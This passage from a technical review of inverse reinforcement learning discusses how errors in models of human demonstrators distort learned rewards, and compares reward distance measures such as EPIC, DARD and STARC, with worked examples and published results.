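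For step 5, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than π. The absurd explanations come close to that limit, because a programmer can build them from π with a few extra lines. One combines the habit planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does.

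Step 6 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They argue that judgements about bias are intricate and vary between cultures, and that thousands of years of thought have produced no simple theory of them. But human behaviour is complicated too, so the shortest program that generates it might still contain people's real goals and biases.

Even then, simplicity would not rule out an explanation that reverses the sign of the correct reward and has the planner reverse it back before planning. This explanation produces identical behaviour, and its program is only a few symbols longer than that of the correct explanation, which is a smaller difference than a change of programming language can make.

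The modest assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that they want the opposite and systematically fail to get it. Other data can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. She would lose only if Bob held a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

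An observer might be able to tell which explanation is right by inspecting her reasoning or by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Using the extra hand requires assuming that she wants the same thing and plans sensibly both times. More hands could not prove this assumption, but it is plausible. The argument therefore shows only that IRL fails without assumptions, and few people attempt it without them. The more important practical question is how wrong the assumptions can be before the learned reward becomes useless.

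### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked this out for the three standard behaviour models, assuming unlimited data. They judge the learned reward by whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order. Both criteria apply only to the environment the demonstrations came from.

| Behaviour model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
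|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | Wrong noise level |
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only changes the scale. If λ is 2 but the learner assumes it is 1, every inferred difference between actions is half its true size, and the actions stay in the same order.

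The wide tolerance listed for Boltzmann rationality is less reassuring when the learned reward is transferred to a new setting. Suppose a traveller usually goes to A but, from an old habit, goes to C more often than to B, although she prefers B. The learner correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. This error doesn't affect the best choice under the learned reward until the road to A closes, when that choice becomes C instead of B.

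A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change the optimal policies under all three models. Skalse and Abate's proof extends to any behaviour model in which the demonstrator ignores reward changes that preserve the ranking of policies, and most natural models probably meet this condition. A demonstrator's false beliefs count as wrong dynamics, so a driver who wrongly expects ice misleads the learner in the same way as a driver responding to real ice that the learner's model omits. These results concern exact agreement and do not show how much harm a small error does.

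### A short-sighted traveller

A small calculation shows how a wrong discount factor can go unnoticed. A traveller at a fork chooses between a near town, one step away, and a far town, two steps away, and stays wherever she arrives. She receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the near town, 3 for each step that ends in the far town, and 0 for a step that ends on the road. On reflection she discounts the future with γ = 0.9, but when she sets off she plans as if γ were 0.5. Her choices follow the maximum-entropy model with λ = 1.

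At the fork, she values the near town at 2 and the far town at 3, so she takes the far road on 73% of trips. The learner is given the near town's value of 1 per step, assumes γ = 0.9 and estimates x, the far town's value per step. Under its assumptions, the near town is worth 10 and the far town 9x. A 73% share requires the far town to be worth 1 more than the near town, so the learner infers that x = 11/9, or about 1.22, when the true value is 3.

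Nothing looks wrong in the original environment. The learned reward predicts the 73% exactly, and an agent trained on it goes to the far town, which is the better choice. Then roadworks make the trip to the far town four steps long.

| | Near town | Far town, two steps | Far town, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, γ = 0.5 (how she plans) | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| True reward, γ = 0.9 (her considered view) | 10 | 27 | 21.9 |
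| Learned reward, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 8.9 |

The agent now goes to the near town and loses 11.9. The far town is worth a trip of up to 11 steps under the true reward, but not even a three-step trip under the learned one.

Watching the traveller on the longer route would hardly reveal the problem. She would now choose the near town on 78% of trips, and the learned reward predicts 75%. An observer would need about 2,300 trips to tell these rates apart with 95% reliability. The learned reward therefore predicts her behaviour in the new environment quite well, even though an agent optimising it would go to the wrong town. A learner that assumed γ = 0.5 would have recovered the value of 3 exactly.

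Deciding whether her short-sightedness is a mistake requires a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If she really cares that little about the future, the near town is the right choice on the longer route, and the agent has done what she wanted.

### How quickly the reward error grows

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong behaviour model can, in the worst case, produce a badly wrong reward. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, the paper constructs a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The construction is contrived, since the demonstrator must depart from the model at precisely the actions that happen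 to be in the data.

Under further conditions, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most (2/c) · D, where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's. The constant c is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. The main condition is, roughly, that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. They found a 3 × 3 gridworld where near-optimal behaviour violates this natural-sounding condition.

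For a short-sighted demonstrator, they bound the divergence itself:

D ≤ 2kR|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where k is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ₁ is the assumed discount factor and γ₂ is the demonstrator's. The denominator makes the bound very sensitive when both factors are close to 1. Mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 gives a bound about six times as large as mistaking 0.5 for 0.9.

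These bounds apply to the error in the reward, not to transfer regret. Hong and colleagues chose to bound reward error because some environments magnify even small differences between rewards, so bounding transfer regret requires knowing something about the new environment. They also assume that the correct behaviour model would identify a single reward, which excludes the ambiguity that potential shaping causes.

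Hong and colleagues got encouraging results in three simulated 8 × 4 gridworlds. The demonstrator could settle at a waypoint worth 1 per step or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and every move had a 30% chance of going astray. They made the demonstrator increasingly short-sighted or increasingly overconfident about its control. In both cases, the reward error grew with the divergence between the demonstrator's behavior and what the model assumed, and small divergences led to small errors.

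Hong and colleagues also had ten volunteers play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a behavioural clone on the pooled games, then gave the learner a series of behaviour models ranging from near-optimal play to the clone. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model approached the clone.

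This is some of the best evidence that better models of people give better rewards, but it is limited. The reward had only one unknown number, the clone represented ten different people, and the last model in the series matched the demonstrator by construction. Hong and colleagues also did not train an agent on the inferred reward in a changed version of the game.

### When a bias helps and when it misleads

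Chan and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the usual assumption of noisy rationality. They simulated demonstrators with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control, each built by altering a term in the equation that an optimal planner solves. The main tests used 20 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate reward functions, and the learner updated its probabilities for the candidates exactly. They scored the learner by log loss, which is low when the learner gives the true reward a high probability.

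When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its log loss was often worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities. Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a learner with the wrong model can become confident in the wrong reward. Hong and colleagues may have found steadier results partly because they measured distance in a single parameter instead of log loss and started from small biases.

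An imperfect model of the demonstrator's bias could still help. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. When the demonstrator was short-sighted, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. In the random MDPs, this was true for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on loss aversion. They illustrate why with a simulated driving task in which a car had to merge into traffic and the learner had to work out which of four reward settings the driver had.

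A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four settings, so the log loss was 1.383, almost the same as if the learner had given each setting a probability of one quarter. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, so the log loss fell to 0.690. A simulation with a perfectly rational demonstrator can therefore make IRL look worse than it would be with people, but only if the learner has a good model of their irrationality.

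### Learning the bias from data

If a person's biases are unknown, the learner could try to infer them along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a neural network that imitates the demonstrator's planning. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, the network starts by imitating an optimal planner and adjusts from there.

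The experiments used random 14 × 14 gridworlds, 8,000 demonstrations and 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it planned with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The "tempted" demonstrator overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that it will give in to them.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisy | Learns bias, some rewards known | Learns bias, starts near optimal | Exact planner, fixed model |
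|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and tempted | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues stress that replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the demonstrator's bias improved it. This was true for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner reached 98.1% and the learned planners less than 90%, but not on average, because the exact planner with its fixed model did terribly with some noisy demonstrators. Learning the bias was therefore safer when the experimenter didn't know what sort of demonstrator to expect.

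The most useful result for validation comes from the version that did not assume near-optimality. When its network learned the planner and reward together from scratch, the inferred reward earned an average of only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version best predicted what demonstrators would do in new gridworlds with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect this, because a wrong planner and a wrong reward can together give good predictions, even after the environment changes.

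All of these demonstrators were simulated, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the work needs to be extended to real people. It is realistic to assume that the reward is known in some tasks when the setting is a game with a score, but much less so when it is a doctor's decisions.

### Human and simulated demonstrators on the same task

Direct comparisons come mostly from imitation learning. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, then rewards the agent when the classifier attributes its behaviour to the demonstrator. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both a person and a trained reinforcement learning agent.

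The best design depended on whether the demonstrations were artificial or human. Let D be the classifier's probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The best reward was log D − log(1 − D) with artificial demonstrations and −log(1 − D) with human ones. On the door task with human data, the agent did better when the classifier received only the states, without the demonstrator's actions. A researcher who tuned the method on artificial demonstrations would have chosen the wrong settings for human ones.

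More recent work on robots also finds a large gap, and suggests that skilful artificial demonstrations are not necessarily good training data. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a robot policy trained on human demonstrations had an average success rate of 97.7% across three groups of tasks, compared with 56.7% for one trained on synthetic demonstrations. The comparison matched the number of episodes, the source of starting conditions and the amount of training, and every synthetic episode was a success. On one group of tasks, limiting speed and rotation in the synthetic demonstrations to human levels raised the success rate only from 55.3% to 60.2%, so unnaturally fast movement explains little of the gap.

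Synthetic data can work much better when it starts from human behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes MimicGen, a system that adapted about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. Policies trained on the adapted demonstrations performed about as well as policies trained on additional human ones. The survey notes that adapted demonstrations carry over human habits as well as skill, whereas motion planners move more smoothly and directly than a person would. None of these robot studies measured whether a learned reward transfers, but they give strong reason not to assume that a result with simulated demonstrators will hold for people.

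To test this, an experimenter would repeat a simulation study with human demonstrators, keeping the environment, starting conditions, amount of data and algorithm fixed. The experimenter would pay people according to an explicit score, so that the true reward is at least approximately known. People may still care about effort or boredom, so the payment has to be large enough to matter. The simulated demonstrators should earn about the same average score as the people; otherwise, a difference in results might only reflect skill.

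The experimenter would then learn one reward from each group, change the environment, train a new agent on each reward and compare the agents' transfer regret. The door and hammer tasks would be convenient to start with because they already have a known score and both kinds of demonstration. A third group of demonstrators, simulated with biases estimated from how the people played, would show how much of any gap a better behaviour model could close.

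## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

An experiment like that is slow because it requires training a new agent for every learned reward and every changed environment. If an agent then does badly, the cause may be a bad reward or a failed training run. When the experimenter knows the true reward, comparing the two reward functions directly is faster.

### Why subtraction misleads

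Suppose an agent chooses between two states, 0 and 1, at every step. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in state 1 and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table compares the true reward with a copy shaped using a potential Φ of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and with a reversed reward.

| Step | True reward | Shaped copy | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
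| 0 to 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The shaped copy has the same optimal policy as the true reward, and the reversed reward has the opposite one. But the root-mean-square difference from the true reward is 6.7 for the shaped copy and only 1.4 for the reversed reward, so the reversed reward wrongly appears to be the better match.

Scale causes a similar problem. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward with very small values and its negative are numerically almost identical, yet rank policies in opposite orders.

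### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore both shaping and scale. It begins by converting each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

E stands for an average, S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. Raising Φ(s) lowers both the shaped reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

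In the two-state example, with both states equally likely, the true reward averages 0.5 over the steps from each state. The shaped copy averages 5 over steps from state 0 and −5 over steps from state 1. The canonical reward for the step from 0 to 1 is therefore 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5 for the true reward and 10 − 4.5 − 5 − 0 = 0.5 for the shaped copy. In both cases, the canonical reward is 0.5 for every step that ends in state 1 and −0.5 for every step that ends in state 0.

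The remaining step is to calculate the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is their correlation over a coverage distribution, the weighted set of transitions on which the experimenter compares them. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The shaped copy is therefore at distance 0 from the true reward, and the reversed reward is at distance 1.

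### Rewards that agree until the agent slips

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a 3 × 3 gridworld. If every move goes where the agent intends, the two have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. An experimenter who trained an agent on each would see identical behaviour and might conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

Under Cliff, however, a wrong step can take the agent over an edge, for a penalty of 4. When the risk of slipping is significant, the optimal policy for Cliff follows the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Computing this distance reveals the difference without building the slippery version, but it doesn't show how much the difference would reduce the agent's return there.

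### From distance to regret

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on that cost. Let R be the true reward, ‖R‖ its size (the L2 norm) and D its EPIC distance from the learned reward. An agent that optimises the learned reward then has a regret of at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

The bound holds under any dynamics, provided that the coverage distribution includes every transition that the optimal policy for either reward makes. The constant K depends on how well the distribution covers those transitions. K times a transition's coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step, so no K is large enough if one of the policies makes a transition that has no coverage.

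The bound shows that regret falls to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to certify a reward. In the two-state example, uniform coverage of every combination of state, action and next state gives a K of up to 8. No policy's regret can exceed 10 in this example, and with K = 8 the bound falls below 10 only if the distance is less than about 0.01, which requires a correlation above about 0.9998.

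### A reward built to fool the test

To show what a comparison can miss when coverage is poor, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage. In their simulated maze, an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for three sources of coverage. The regression reward is a neural network fitted to the true reward's scores.

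| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, compared with itself | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

On expert data, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward. Even on random data, it appears closer to the true reward than the regression reward does. Yet policies trained on Mirage did terribly, while those trained on the regression reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The expert goes straight to the goal, and random actions rarely take the agent around the wall. Mixing expert and random actions works better because the expert's actions take the agent past the wall and the random actions then make it wander.

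The choice of coverage mattered much less for ordinary learned rewards. Their distances varied by less than a factor of two across the three sources, and their order stayed the same. The two rewards from adversarial IRL were always farthest away, and policies retrained on them also did badly.

Mirage is consistent with the regret bound because its optimal policy spends its time near the distant state, which the expert data barely covers, so K is enormous. But checking K requires knowing where an agent trained on the learned reward would go, and the point of measuring a distance was to avoid that training. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which makes such gaps less likely but cannot rule them out.

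### Why low error on the data is not enough

Measuring a learned reward's error on withheld data, the simplest way to validate it, has the same problem. In the junction example, staying at A, B or C earns a reward of 2, 1 or 0 per step. Suppose 899 of every 1,000 recorded arrivals are at A, 100 at B and 1 at C. A learned reward that is exactly right for A and B but gives 3 for C has a mean squared error of only 0.009. An agent trained on it goes to C every time and loses 20, the most it could lose.

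A small enough error would rule this out. For C to overtake A, the learned reward has to close a gap of 2 between them, which on this data requires a mean squared error of at least about 0.004. With any lower error, the agent still goes to A. But this threshold shrinks as the share of arrivals at C falls, so no single error figure is safe for every dataset. If only one arrival in a million were at C, the threshold would be about 0.000004.

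Optimisation makes the problem worse because it moves the agent towards whatever the learned reward overrates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this in language models. Developers fit a reward model to one model's answers, then use it to train a policy whose answers become less and less like those. Refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on the kinds of answer the current policy gives, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. An experimenter could weight validation errors in the same way.

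Accuracy in ranking pairs of outcomes also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy quickly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward much more slowly than training with one that gets most pairs wrong. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy currently produces, so the training algorithm has only small score differences to learn from.

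### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages over all pairs of states, including pairs with no possible step between them. For a household robot, this means evaluating the learned reward on a step that teleports the robot across a room. A neural network trained on real movements gives arbitrary values for such steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to possible steps:

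C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The Pearson distance is the same as before.

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD and EPIC in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving obstacles, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They learned one reward function by regression and another from comparisons between pairs of runs. The table shows distances from the true reward, computed with coverage from random actions and multiplied by 1,000. It also shows the return, under the true reward, of policies trained on each learned reward.

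| Simulation and learned reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 110 | 697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rated both rewards as almost unrelated to the true one, although policies trained on them did well. Wulfe and colleagues had chosen input features to expose this weakness. In Reacher, EPIC rated the comparison reward as closer to the truth than the regression reward, even though policies trained on it earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both settings, though none of them came from IRL. However, a DARD distance of 110 corresponded to a small loss in Bouncing Balls and one of 63.5 to a large loss in Reacher, so no fixed threshold would separate good rewards from bad ones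 in both settings.

Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unreliable when neighbouring steps all have similar rewards, as when a robot moves a tiny distance at each step, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. They also gave no regret bound for DARD. Its last term can still include impossible steps, since S″ follows s′ rather than S′.

### STARC and two-sided regret bounds

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). Their canonical form removes shaping and also evens out the rewards for an action's possible next states, keeping only the average, since nothing else about them affects behaviour while the dynamics stay the same. One such form is

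c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is the next state under the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return under R from starting in s and following some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. In the two-state example this again gives 0.5 and −0.5 for both the true reward and its shaped copy. The calculation then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

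The regret bounds concern the true return lost by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. This loss is at most U × range × distance, and for some such pair of policies it is at least L × range × distance. The range is the difference between the best and worst true returns available in the environment, and U and L are positive constants for a given environment. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

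Both bounds follow from the geometry of the problem. One can describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. Its return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by that transition's reward. A reward is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and optimising it means going as far as possible in that direction within the region that policies can reach. Shaping and evening out have no effect on movement within this region, so after removing them and the scale, only the angle between the two rewards remains. If the angle is small, a move that gains under the learned reward can't lose much under the true one, but if it is large, some such moves within the region lose a lot.

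Skalse and colleagues also criticise the EPIC bound for comparing the loss with the size of the reward instead of with the range of possible returns. A reward may include huge values that add almost the same amount to every policy's return. A loss that is small compared with those values could still be nearly as large as the range of possible returns.

They tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated regret only for policies optimal for one of the two reward functions, not for the worst pair of policies.

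| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

By this measure, STARC accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for the other two. The correlations also depended on details of the calculation. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one poor choice for EPIC lowered EPIC's to 0.052. The test measured regret under the same dynamics that STARC and DARD used, so the results don't reflect EPIC's coverage of other dynamics.

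STARC is also hard to estimate in larger environments. The version used in Reacher runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. There, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the reversed reward at 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the five rewards in the right order, but a learned reward with an estimate of 0.90 could be equivalent to the true one.

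### Whether to include the dynamics

Using an environment's dynamics makes a distance more accurate there but less informative about other environments. In the earlier example, the reward that gives 11 for taking the first road was learned before roadworks diverted that road from A to C. Before the diversion, its STARC distance from the true reward is 0, because the two rank every policy in the same order. After the diversion, the distance is about 1.07 out of 2. EPIC gives a distance above zero even before the diversion if its coverage includes steps from the junction to the wrong places.

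Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a real limitation, because an experimenter can calculate the distance using only samples from the environment where the agent will act. This works when that environment is known and can be simulated. Of the three distances, only EPIC is designed for cases where it isn't, but EPIC relies on the learned reward's values for steps that nobody has observed. A sensible compromise is to calculate STARC separately for each plausible change in the dynamics and report the largest distance.

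### Newer measures

Real datasets contain only a small fraction of all conceivable transitions, a problem that Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. A 10 × 10 gridworld has at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 different transitions. In a larger grid with the same restriction, EPIC was nearly as bad at recognising a shaped copy as a comparison that made no correction for shaping. The paper's Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to the canonical form, chosen so that shaping cancels out using mostly transitions that the data is likely to contain.

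Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD on hand-written rewards and on rewards learned by three IRL methods, checking whether it could identify which agent a reward came from. It was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons, but the gains were often small. For adversarial IRL rewards learned from hospital records, accuracy was 63.3% with SRRD and 60.7% with EPIC. These results show that rewards learned from the same agent tend to be closer together, but not that a small SRRD distance means low regret. The researchers do prove an upper bound on regret for the exact version of SRRD, but that version requires the full reward function.

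One objection to STARC is that it needs value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. This is a fair objection for large environments, though STARC needs only the value of one fixed policy and doesn't have to find the best one.

Other recent work chooses the measure according to how the reward will be used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes measures ranging from weak ones, which require only the best action to match, to strong ones, which require the whole reward to match. Lazzati and Metelli define separate distances for planning and for comparing policies. Their planning distance is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in the given environment, so it would not detect the confusion of B and C while the road to A was open.

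### When nobody knows the true reward

All these distances need a reference reward to compare the learned reward with, so Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend them for datasets that include true rewards. A taxi driver's GPS traces, for example, do not include true rewards.

Researchers can compare a learned reward with a proxy for the true reward, such as a reward fitted to a much larger set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.1 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.2 of the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks where the true reward is available but takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows how far the proxy is from the true reward, so the comparison shows only how closely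 the learned reward agrees with the proxy. If both were fitted using the same model of human behaviour, they may share its mistakes.

Another option is to learn several rewards with different methods or data and compare them. Gleave and colleagues argue that larger clusters of similar rewards are more likely to be correct. This is reasonable only if the methods fail in different ways. Methods that all assumed γ = 0.9 for the short-sighted traveller would all undervalue the far town, so their agreement would not show that they were right. Disagreement is more conclusive because, by the triangle inequality, if two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

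Human judgements provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model of how the demonstrations were produced. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of runs with the ranking by return under the learned reward. If P pairs of runs are in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs are in opposite orders, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), with a correction for ties. It ranges from −1 to 1.

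Their example is a reward that gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward agrees with people's preferences on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The runs in each pair must start from the same state or the same distribution of states, because otherwise shaping can change the result.

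In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose the better of two rewards 93% of the time when shown the coefficient, up from 65% without it. This shows that practitioners can use the coefficient, but it doesn't show that people rank runs reliably, because the study's "expert" rankings came from the task's own score. The number of judgements needed also varies. Twelve runs were enough in Muslimani and colleagues' 4 × 4 gridworld. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used a vision-language model as the judge in a racing game, needed about 100 comparisons before the coefficient predicted the judge's preferences between trained agents comfortably better than chance.

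*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of training policies, partly because it covers every run, not only those the reward ranks highest. This can be a weakness when an agent will optimise the reward. Suppose a learned reward ranks 1,000 runs perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 999 of 499,500 pairs wrong, so its coefficient is 0.996, but an agent trained on it would aim for the worst run. The runs that people judge should therefore include those the learned reward scores highest.

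## Training a new policy on the learned reward

Training an agent on a learned reward is the surest way to find the behaviour that the reward scores highest. In the retraining test, an experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch and scores that policy by the true reward. In the original environment, this shows whether the learned reward is enough to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. The experimenter can also run the test in a changed environment to see whether the reward transfers, and can estimate transfer regret by measuring how much less true reward the new policy earns than a policy trained there on the true reward.

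Gleave and colleagues note that, since the earliest work on IRL, researchers have judged learned rewards by the policies trained on them. They credit the idea of training the new policy in a changed environment to Fu, Luo and Levine's *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

### Why the original policy is weak evidence

Many IRL methods train a policy together with the reward. The algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy, adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations score higher than the policy's behaviour, and trains the policy a little further on the new reward. If the policy ends up behaving like the demonstrator, that does not necessarily mean the learned reward is good.

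During inverse reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a long series of rewards, but only the last one is kept. Suppose an early version of the reward trains a robot to leave a corner. Once the robot stops going there, the algorithm gets no more data from the corner, and later updates to the reward can change the corner's score without affecting the robot's behaviour. The robot still avoids the corner because of its earlier training, but a new robot trained on the final reward may get stuck there. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method with this problem has really learned a policy rather than a reward, and that the reward was only an aid to training.

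*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the original policy with new ones in a simple simulation, where a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane. It tested its own method, also called BC-IRL; adversarial IRL, the method Fu and colleagues proposed; guided cost learning, which fits a maximum-entropy reward using sampled behaviour; and the method of *f-IRL* (2020), which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state. The table shows the final squared distance from the goal, averaged over three training runs. The new starting positions do not overlap with the old ones.

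| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning produced the best original policy but the worst reward. Adversarial IRL and f-IRL passed the test with the old starting positions but did much worse with the new ones, although adversarial IRL's results varied widely (0.53, with a standard error of 0.78).

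### How adversarial IRL tries to remove shaping

Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the current policy π. The classifier has a particular form:

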